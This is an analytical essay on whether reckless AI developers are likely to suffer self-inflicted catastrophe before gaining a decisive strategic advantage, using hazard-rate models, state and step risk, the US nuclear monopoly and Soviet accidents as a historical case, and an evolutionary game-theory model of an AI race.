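# Will a reckless AI developer fail before it wins? Time to self-inflicted catastrophe against time to a decisive strategic advantage

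## The two clocks and how to compare them

A company or government that skips safety work may develop a given AI capability earlier than one that does the work. An early lead in AI may be a large advantage, possibly so large that no rival could catch up, so a race might favor the least careful developer. One reply is that developers who take dangerous risks eventually ruin themselves, and the careful ones then take the lead.

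The reply relies on a selection effect called culling, in which self-inflicted catastrophes remove reckless actors and leave a field that is more prudent on average than it was at the start. A reckless actor here is a developer or state that gives up safety for speed, while a prudent actor accepts delay to lower its risk. A self-inflicted catastrophe is a disaster that results from an actor's own risk-taking and ends its ability to compete. Whether culling works depends on which comes first for the reckless actor, its own catastrophe or a lead that nobody can reverse. The two clocks measure the time to each of these events.

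Accidents can cull reckless developers only if some developers are more prudent than others and stay that way. If every developer runs about the same risk, the survivors are just lucky. A careful developer that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless rival is no longer a prudent actor that could take the lead if that rival fails.

The catastrophe has to be large enough to knock the reckless developer out of the race, which a fine and a bad quarter would not do, but small enough to leave a prudent rival standing. Several writers on AI catastrophe have in mind a disaster that takes everyone down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms whose race exposes both to a common disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, whichever was ahead. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* makes the same point about states: one that loses control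 of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers all the others. A shared disaster can still deter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the danger is high enough, both firms racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium (a pattern of play that neither firm would gain by leaving), because each has its own profits to lose. But this deterrence depends on foresight, which the developers that culling is supposed to remove lack.

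Selection also needs time. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines futures that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen, using the spread of agriculture as a historical case. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, and over thousands of years of fighting for territory the larger populations won. Selection favoured the ability to hold land, whether or not it made anyone better off. A race between AI developers would likewise favour whatever wins races, so prudent developers would benefit only if accidents removed reckless ones before their speed won them the race. Assadi also argues that rapid technological change hinders selection, because a practice that is advantageous at one level of technology has no time to spread before the next level arrives. If so, selection may not work well in the middle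 of a technological upheaval.

Competition can also stop. Assadi writes that a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defence could in principle end this kind of selection. If a reckless actor establishes a world government by conquest, selection ends with that actor in charge.

### What counts as winning

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in a post that Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis. An actor can have this advantage without using it. Bostrom calls the result of using it a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

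A decisive strategic advantage takes more than being much more powerful than an opponent, as Mateusz points out. The United States outmatched its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The people of North Sentinel Island, a few hundred at most with stone-age tools, have met every attempt at contact with violence, and modern states have not brought them into modern civilization, though Mateusz concedes that those states had little to gain there. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from future attacks as well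 as present ones.

An AI system might be able to ruin its developer, and much else, before any AI system could give its developer a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz explicitly allows that AI could be capable of destabilising civilization without being able to reliably tilt the geopolitical order towards one side. So the catastrophe clock probably starts first, which is a point in favour of culling. How much earlier it starts depends on how fast AI improves from the first level of capability to the second.

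That period of improvement is the takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by clock time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He set the end point at an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls this the classic definition and complains that both its start and its end are hard to pin down. She would rather ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. If that pace turns a six-month lead in AI into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, she thinks the leader can probably impose its will on everyone else.

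A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the front-runner stays six months ahead of its nearest rival on the same path, and capability doubles at regular intervals. If a doubling takes a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it takes a month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it takes a week, about 67 million times. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his view that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. It also reports his conclusion that a project that begins its takeoff just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

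Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a dissent to the same post. He argued that new technologies usually diffuse, and that a small group with a better technology tends to sell or lease it, after which larger groups overtake the small one. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. That increase is a little over thirteen doublings, so a team with a six-month lead would have to double its capability about every two weeks, on the crude assumption that productivity and capability rise together. One commenter objected that nobody needs to outproduce the world to dominate it. Controlling the right fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, as might stealing faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied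 that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with large-scale theft.

The disagreement is mainly about whether AI capabilities will change very fast. Christiano accepted that such changes could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he doubted they would come. Without them, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. For both men, then, speed is what turns a lead into a decisive one. A fast takeoff makes culling less likely because it leaves less time for the reckless actor to have its accident and makes a modest lead more likely to be enough.

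### Hazard rates and competing risks

Comparing the two clocks requires the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the event happens within the period is 1 − e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on regulating the pace of AI, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and makes the probability of catastrophe within the year about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because an actor that has already failed cannot fail again. This gap is trivial when the cumulative hazard is low but becomes large as it rises. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a cumulative hazard of 3 means 95 percent.

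Suppose a reckless actor has a constant hazard rate λ of self-inflicted catastrophe and needs a fixed time T to win. It avoids catastrophe long enough to win with probability e^(−λT). For illustration, let λ be 5 percent a year. If winning takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard λT is 0.075 and the actor has a 93 percent chance of succeeding. With the same hazard rate, an actor that needs 30 years faces a cumulative hazard of 1.5 and has a 22 percent chance.

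We can also solve the formula for time or for the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 0.05 a year, an actor reaches an even chance of catastrophe only after about 14 years. Catastrophe would have an even chance of stopping an 18-month sprint if the hazard rate were about 0.46 a year, or nine times as high.

Nobody knows T in advance, of course. One way to let it vary is to give victory a constant hazard rate of its own, μ. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, because either event ends the process and the question is which gets there first. At time t the actor is still in the race with probability e^(−(λ+μ)t), and its chance of winning in the next instant is μ dt. Adding up the product over all t gives the probability that victory comes first:

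μ/(λ+μ)

If victory is nine times as likely as catastrophe in any given month, victory comes first nine times out of ten.

With λ at 5 percent a year and an expected 18 months to victory, μ is 0.67 a year and the formula again gives a 93 percent chance of winning before a catastrophe. With an expected 30 years it gives 40 percent, compared with 22 percent from the fixed-time formula. The chance is higher because an uncertain victory date allows for wins in the first few years, before much hazard has built up, and the gain from these possible early wins outweighs the loss from possible late ones. Uncertainty about when somebody wins therefore helps the reckless actor a lot in a long race but hardly at all in a short one.

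Cutting safety work presumably raises the hazard of catastrophe, λ, but it also raises the rate of progress towards victory, μ, or there would be no reason to cut it. If a developer doubles both, μ/(λ+μ) does not change. The reckless developer is then no more likely than a careful one to fail before it wins, and it is likely to win sooner. It is more likely to fail first only if cutting safety work raises λ by a larger proportion than μ.

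### Why expected times mislead

A crude way to forecast the outcome is to compare the expected time to catastrophe with the expected time to victory and bet on whichever is shorter. At a 5 percent annual risk, the expected time to catastrophe is 20 years, so by this method the reckless actor would fail in a 30-year race.

Relying on an accident to stop a single reckless developer is a reasonable bet, since it works 78 percent of the time. With several developers, it works only if every one of them fails. Suppose five reckless developers each have the same 22 percent chance of lasting the 30 years, and their accidents are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.777 to the fifth power, or about 28 percent, so at least one lasts 72 percent of the time. With ten developers, that figure rises to 92 percent.

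The 72 percent figure assumes that the five developers' outcomes are independent. Developers that use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and share the same blind spots would tend to fail together or get through together. If all five always had the same outcome, the chance that at least one gets through would fall to 22 percent, the same as for any one of them. Real developers are presumably somewhere in between, so the chance that at least one gets through is still well above the chance for any particular one.

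The shortcut can also err in the opposite direction, understating the risk of early failure, when the hazard rate is unknown. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent a year, the expected time to catastrophe is 52.5 years, the average of 100 years at the low rate and 5 years at the high one. The average is long because some actors survive for a very long time, but 48 percent fail within ten years (10 percent at the low rate and 86 percent at the high one). With a known, constant hazard and the same expected time of 52.5 years, only 17 percent would fail within ten years.

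Averaging the hazard rates instead of the times works no better. At the mean rate of 10.5 percent a year, only 4 percent of actors would last 30 years. The true figure is 37 percent, and nearly all of those survivors come from the mild case.

The same numbers can describe a population instead of one observer's uncertainty. Half the actors face a hazard of 1 percent a year, the other half face 20 percent, and nobody wins in the meantime. As catastrophes cull the reckless actors, the prudent share of survivors rises from 50 percent to 57 percent after 18 months, 87 percent after ten years and 99.7 percent after 30 years. In general, culling over T years multiplies the ratio of prudent to reckless survivors by e^(ΔλT), where Δλ is the difference between their annual hazard rates. A short race therefore needs a much larger difference in hazard rates to produce as much selection as a long one.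 For an outsider, ten years without a catastrophe would be fairly good evidence that a developer belongs to the prudent group, but 18 months would be weak evidence, even with a twentyfold difference in hazard between the groups.

### Danger per month and danger per step

The comparison so far assumes that danger accumulates over time, so that finishing sooner always reduces it, but not all dangers work this way. Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates the distinction with asteroids and superintelligence. The risk of an asteroid strike is a state risk, which comes from being in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Creating the first superintelligent AI is a step risk. The danger is concentrated around that single event, and waiting before or after it does not add to the risk.

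Gan applies the distinction to AI developers. State hazard comes from running an existing model, and it accumulates with each month in service because the model might do something its developers never intended. Step hazard comes from building the next, stronger model, since nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave. Step hazard depends on how much capability the developer adds, however long that takes. A slower developer makes the same gains over more months, so it accumulates more state hazard, while its total step hazard stays the same. During a pause nobody is building a stronger model, so there is no step hazard, but the models already in service can still cause a disaster.

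With both hazards included, the actor gets through with probability e^(−(hT+S)), where h is the state hazard per year, T is the length of the race in years, and S is the total step hazard of the climb to a decisive strategic advantage. If h stays at 5 percent a year and S is 0.5, again for illustration only, the actor has a 14 percent chance of winning a 30-year race and a 56 percent chance of winning an 18-month one. Even an instantaneous race would give it only a 61 percent chance, because speed does not reduce S. In a very short takeoff, the state hazard is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining chance that an accident stops the reckless actor comes from the step hazard.

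*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the distinction to economic growth and human survival. It begins with pure state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and defines cumulative risk as the area under the hazard curve over time. The faster civilization moves through a level of technology, the less time it spends there, so doubling the speed through a dangerous stretch halves the risk from it. This holds even when acceleration brings a higher hazard rate forward and people living at the time see the danger rise. If cumulative risk was finite to begin with, acceleration lowers it. If it was infinite, catastrophe was already certain, and a temporary acceleration does not prevent it. Permanent stagnation is fatal in this model, since a positive hazard rate that lasts forever eventually leads to catastrophe. A revised version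 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

That result concerns humanity as a whole and uses one clock. The same mathematics applies to a single reckless developer, but the implication is reversed. The faster the developer passes through the dangerous levels, the less likely its own accident is to stop it, which is bad for anyone relying on accidents.

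The intuition that speed must be dangerous usually rests on step hazard. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader imagined growth halting for a thousand years. In the model under discussion, the hazard would stay constant and the probability of extinction would keep rising, but the reader expected the hazard to drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. The reader also thought it would be very risky for civilization to leap to the end of growth in an instant, though the model seemed to make that almost perfectly safe.

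Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this other kind of danger "transition risk", and they find that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on it without a policy response. If each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. They compare this to the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model. Only giving up the later experiments altogether would lower the risk. The number of experiments run at once may also matter. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they consider a hazard rate that is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so doubling that rate more than doubles the danger. Faster growth then increases transition risk. A developer that trains several untested systems in parallel might be in that position.

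The rule that speed leaves step hazard unchanged also needs care because it assumes that nobody learns anything useful in the extra months. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model, so a developer that slows down and spends the time on safety faces less danger at each step. A developer that slows down and does nothing else faces the same step hazard and more state hazard.

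Fudenberg and Koh link the two differently. In their model, the hazard depends on how far the most capable AI exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, and racing widens the gap. Suppose the hazard is proportional to that gap, and capability starts equal to the threshold. The cumulative hazard of reaching a given capability is then proportional to (a − g)/a², where a is the speed of development and g the speed of safety progress. It is zero for a developer that keeps pace with safety, peaks for one that goes twice as fast, and then falls because the shorter exposure outweighs the wider gap. With g set to 1, it is 0.25 at twice the speed of safety progress, 0.16 at five times and 0.09 at ten times. If a disaster removed only the developer responsible (in Fudenberg and Koh's model it ends both firms), moderately reckless developers would be the most likely to be eliminated, and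 a developer already moving much faster than safety progress could lower its chance of being stopped by going faster still.

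## Nuclear weapons: a four-year monopoly and decades of accidents

Nuclear weapons are probably the best historical case for comparing the time to a self-inflicted catastrophe with the time to a decisive strategic advantage, because the record of each is long enough to study. The United States was the only nuclear power from the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949, a little over 49 months. Both countries continued to have nuclear accidents for decades afterward, which gives some idea of how often such accidents happen and how much they harm the state responsible.

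### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

To plan around the monopoly, American leaders had to guess how long it would last, and most of them overestimated it. The forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The Office of Reports and Estimates was the CIA's analytical branch.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
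|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 | 2 years late |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 | 2 years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | 2 years late |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | up to 4 years late |
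| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | at least 3 years late |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | August 24, 1949 | most likely mid-1953 | nearly 4 years late |

The last of these came out five days before the Soviet test. In a thesis on American atomic intelligence, Houghton writes that the Soviets built their bomb in half the time American intelligence had predicted.

Groves was the worst forecaster in the table, although he was the best informed. He knew the closely guarded secret that an Anglo-American trust under his direction controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He was also an engineer, and he thought the hard part of making a bomb was building the factories. As late as June 1948, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he told the public that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent them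 complete blueprints at the end of the war. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves had in mind were real and slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished economy to build bombs and to strip Eastern Europe of heavy industry to help.

The CIA's analysts also relied too heavily on evidence that the Soviets were short of uranium. Starting in December 1946, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, told Western intelligence that the plant was making calcium for the Soviet Union that was pure enough to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury reports that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts knew about the shipments but discounted them because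 prewar geological surveys showed too little Soviet uranium to support a project of that size. They had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

These errors help explain American restraint during the monopoly. A government that expects to be alone with a weapon for ten or fifteen years has less reason to gamble on using it in the first four. Groves's forecasts can't have been the main cause, since many people in Washington had heard shorter ones, but they would have made waiting seem less risky.

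### Why the monopoly was not decisive

The United States had few usable weapons in the first years of its monopoly. Its stockpile was 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949 (Department of Energy, 1993). Military planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), and the armed forces had no teams to assemble the bombs they had. A witness recalled that President Truman looked grim and gray when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

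By the planners' own standard, the United States did not have enough bombs to win until after its monopoly had ended. It had 3 percent of the 400 bombs it needed in 1947 and 43 percent in the year the monopoly ended. It passed 400 only in 1951, when it had 438.

Even with enough bombs, the outcome would have been uncertain. A commenter on Katja Grace's post about Bostrom's book suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly rebuilding its supply of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second argument seems stronger for an attack with 9 or 13 bombs, though nobody can be sure what would have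 happened.

Some people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. The best known is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose views commentators have often reduced to a call for bombing Russia. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions:

- The West should attack the Soviet Union now or soon.
- The West should threaten war unless the Soviets accept international controls, and they will probably accept.
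- The West should make the same threat even though the Soviets will probably refuse.

Perkins finds the second position in Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1947, and *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* also argues that he proposed a threat in order to prevent a war. Russell had rejected the first position in a letter of September 1945. He wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. By May 1948 he was more pessimistic. In a private letter he took the third position, endorsing the threat but adding that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

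Russell's argument depended on how long the West's atomic monopoly would last. In 1947 he said that if the West confronted the Soviets within about two years, they would still have no atomic bombs, and any war might end before it caused complete ruin. The argument no longer worked after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The mathematician John von Neumann was more direct. He is widely quoted as saying in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb but had only a handful of weapons. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957) later credited von Neumann with immeasurably strengthening the West's position in the nuclear arms race.

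Military planners also took preventive war seriously. Perkins mentions secret Pentagon plans, including BROILER and TROJAN, that featured surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced postwar planning, but that American leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a national ideal.

The United States could also have turned its monopoly into something permanent by peaceful means. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its weapons to an international agency that controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for a breach. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could expect to lose any vote.

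The shortage of bombs explains why nobody won a nuclear war in 1947, but not why the United States held back later. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* puts the Soviet arsenal at 25 weapons in 1951, and in 1957 it still gives the United States about ten times as many as its rival (6,444 to 660). Bostrom allows that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during the monopoly and for some time afterwards. He thinks it did not take over the world mostly because states rarely stake everything they have on a chance of getting much more, and because conquest by nuclear war would have taken an appalling toll in lives and money, even against an opponent without the bomb. The American lead was nowhere near the kind of technological superiority that he says would change this, such as the ability to disarm all other countries without killing anyone.

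### Leads in other technology races

The 49-month lead was long by Cold War standards. Bostrom compared it with five other races for technologies that the superpowers valued for military or symbolic reasons. The second country trailed the first by roughly 1 month in putting a person in space, 4 in launching a satellite, 4 in building an intercontinental missile, 36 in building a hydrogen bomb and 60 in building missiles with several independently aimed warheads. With the atomic bomb included, the median gap is 20 months. The leader also varied, with the Soviet Union winning both space races.

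These figures depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb runs from the American test of November 1952 to the Soviet two-stage bomb of November 1955. But the Soviets had already tested a cruder weapon, which got part of its energy from fusion, in August 1953. Measured to that test, the gap was nine months. Gordin complains of a similar ambiguity in the atomic forecasts, where "five years" might mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile.

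None of these leads was decisive at the speed those technologies developed. The longest lasted five years and did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. Spies, published research and the knowledge that the technology was possible helped the followers catch up. Gordin adds that no country has built its first atomic bomb faster than the three and a half years the Manhattan Project took. A rival starting from nothing in 1945 could hardly have caught up much sooner than the Soviets, who had started on the physics during the war.

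### The dangers of building and keeping the bomb

In 1942, at the start of the American program, physicists worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) collects several accounts of this fear. Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk. He later decided that he would stop the project if the probability was above about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly below that. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that a similar fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb.

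Polborn reasonably calls the precision of Compton's figure a fantasy. Under any one physical model, the atmosphere either ignites or does not, so the real risk was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. Bomb designers did make that kind of mistake with an early hydrogen bomb test, which released two and a half times the energy they had calculated because they had treated one isotope of lithium as nearly inert. Polborn suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate of the chance of igniting the atmosphere.

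This was an extreme step hazard, and because everyone shared it, it could not have eliminated one competitor and spared the rest. Polborn models this kind of disaster, with the least restrained competitor setting the level of danger for everyone. A more careful competitor gains no safety and lowers its own chance of winning, so in any pure-strategy equilibrium all competitors are equally reckless. If the model is right, a shared danger leaves no careful competitor in the race to benefit from another's failure.

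The accidents during the monopoly were small. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, dropped a brick of tungsten carbide onto an assembly around a plutonium core and started a brief chain reaction. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core when his screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand but continued to make weapons.

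Accidents with finished weapons came later. In 1981 the Department of Defense published a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Aircraft crashed or burned with bombs aboard, and some bombs disappeared at sea. In several cases the conventional explosive in a weapon went off and spread radioactive material. None caused a nuclear explosion, but one came close in January 1961, when a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating.

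Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are too few to estimate a small probability well. Even if each had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, the United States would have had a 5 percent chance of getting through all 32 without one. In 1968 the Pentagon set a design standard of no more than a one-in-a-million chance per accident. At about one accident a year, the record is consistent with an annual risk anywhere from one in a million to several percent. In any case, an accidental explosion in North Carolina would have been terrible, but it would not have taken the United States out of the arms race unless somebody had mistaken it for an attack.

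Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary nearly as widely. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk from one path to war. He counted three events in 50 years, or 6 percent a year, that might have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and gave each a one-in-three chance of doing so. He then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that this would escalate to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance of full-scale war each year. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) modelled a different path, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches. They combined the frequency of known false alarms with guesses about how leaders would react, and got a 90 percent interval of roughly 0.02 to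 7 percent a year.

Over the 40 years after the first Soviet test, Hellman's range compounds to a chance of between 1 and 18 percent. The top of the Barrett range would compound to 94 percent, which would mean both countries were very lucky to survive. The two studies cover different paths and rely on judgment for the steps that matter most, so the lower figures are no more reliable than the higher ones.

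All of these paths need two nuclear powers. During the American monopoly, the Soviet Union had no nuclear arsenal, so a false alarm could not start a nuclear exchange. Most of the risk of catastrophe therefore began only when the United States had lost its advantage, and it then threatened both countries.

### The Soviet Union as the reckless competitor

The Soviet Union is a better test of culling than the United States, because it was racing to catch up and took less care of its own people. Its first plutonium complex, at Mayak in the southern Urals, dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. But the United States was less careful in how it kept its forces ready. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, describes how it flew nuclear-armed bombers around the clock, and he thinks it fortunate that the Soviets did not copy this. The Americans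 stopped the flights in 1968 after serious accidents in Spain and Greenland, so accidents can make a reckless state more careful without eliminating it.

The first large Soviet nuclear accident happened on September 29, 1957, when a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak after its cooling system failed. The accident, named after the nearby town of Kyshtym, spread radioactive fallout over thousands of square kilometres, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people. The Soviet Union was still far behind the United States, so the accident came early enough to stop it from catching up, but the damage was much too small to do so. Plutonium production continued, and the Soviet arsenal grew from 660 weapons in 1957 to 6,129 in 1965, according to CNDP India's table.

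By about 1970 the Soviet Union had reached rough parity in strategic weapons, which both countries acknowledged in the arms control agreements of 1972. It took a little longer to catch up in total warheads. Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) puts the American peak at 31,255 in 1967. The American total then fell, and the Soviet total passed it in the late 1970s.

The other two accidents happened after the Soviet Union had reached military parity with the United States. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept its biological weapons program, which was illegal under a treaty it had signed. On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine exploded during a safety test. By then the Soviet Union had had the bomb for almost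 37 years and parity for about 15.

Chernobyl is the only one of the three that could plausibly be a case of culling. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in 2006 that the disaster was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, even more than his own reforms. His view has some support. The cleanup cost billions of rubles, and the delay in warning the public discredited the government when Gorbachev was asking for trust. The historian Serhii Plokhy has traced how anger over Chernobyl fed the independence movement in Ukraine, whose vote to leave in December 1991 ended the Soviet Union.

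Most accounts of the Soviet collapse give Chernobyl a smaller role. Yegor Gaidar, who ran economic policy in Russia just after the collapse, put more weight on the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which left the government unable to pay for imported grain. Vladislav Zubok blames Gorbachev's reforms, which loosened central control over money and politics before anything could replace it. National movements in the Baltic states and the Caucasus had grievances much older than the reactor. Gorbachev was also not a neutral judge, since blaming Chernobyl shifts blame away from his own decisions.

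Comparing the three accidents also counts against his claim. The government hid Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk, and neither had much political effect. Chernobyl was far larger and harder to conceal, but it also happened under a leader who was beginning to allow public criticism. Without that opening, Soviet citizens might have had much less chance to turn their anger into a movement. The disaster probably sped up a collapse that had several other causes, and it is hard to believe it would have brought down the Soviet Union of 1957.

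Even if Gorbachev was right, the Soviet Union had one state-ending accident in the 42 years between its first bomb and its collapse. That suggests a hazard of about 2.4 percent a year, though one event is very little evidence. At that rate, a state that needed 49 months to turn a monopoly into permanent control would have had a 91 percent chance of succeeding before such an accident. For an even chance of failing in that time, the hazard would have had to be about 17 percent a year, or seven times as high. The arsenal also survived the collapse. Russia inherited it and is still one of the two largest nuclear powers.

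## A model in which the length of the race decides who is selected

The nuclear arms race happened only once, and at most one of its accidents brought down a competitor. Selection works over many trials, so a model can help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study a race for supremacy in some field of AI. Players in this kind of model follow simple rules rather than working out the best strategy. They sometimes copy a player who is doing better, so more successful rules spread.

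### The rules of the race

Two developers compete for a prize B, which goes to the first to complete W steps of development and is split if they finish together. In each round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1), so a developer that always plays unsafe finishes in W/s rounds instead of W. In each round, the developers also share an income b from intermediate products in proportion to their speed.

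A developer that plays unsafely bears the risk itself. A developer that is unsafe in every round has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that probability. In each round, inspectors also have a fixed probability of catching an unsafe developer, which then loses its income for that round.

Each player uses one of three strategies:

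- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which means playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

A population of 100 players runs these races in pairs. From time to time, one player compares its average payoff per round with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. Very rarely, a player tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate the share of time the population spends using each strategy in the long run.

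### When the prize is near

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. With Han and colleagues' example values (B = 10,000, b = 4 and W = 100), the prize is worth 100 per round, while the two developers share an income of only 4. If we ignore the income, the average payoffs per round are as follows, in units of B/W:

| Strategy | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
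|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

The safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival because it finishes second. The speed s appears in the bottom row because the payoffs are averages per round, and a developer that finishes sooner spreads the prize over fewer rounds.

If everyone is safe, each developer averages 1/2. If everyone is unsafe, each averages (1 − p_r)s/2. Universal safety therefore pays better when

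p_r > 1 − 1/s

Selection has a different threshold. A strategy spreads more easily than its competitor if it does better in a population split evenly between the two. For safe play, that means 1/2 has to be greater than (1 − p_r)(s + s/2), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The same threshold applies to conditionally safe players. They fall behind an unsafe rival in the first round, and copying the rival afterwards does not close the gap.

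With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, selection favours unsafe play even though all the developers would earn more if they were all safe. At p_r = 0.6, for example, an unsafe developer loses everything in three races out of five. Developers average 50 per round when all are safe and 30 when all are unsafe, but a single unsafe developer among safe ones averages 60, so others copy it and unsafe play spreads.

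Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Below 0.33, they find that selection favours unsafe play and that unsafe play also yields the highest overall payoff. That payoff includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so it excludes harm to anyone outside the race.

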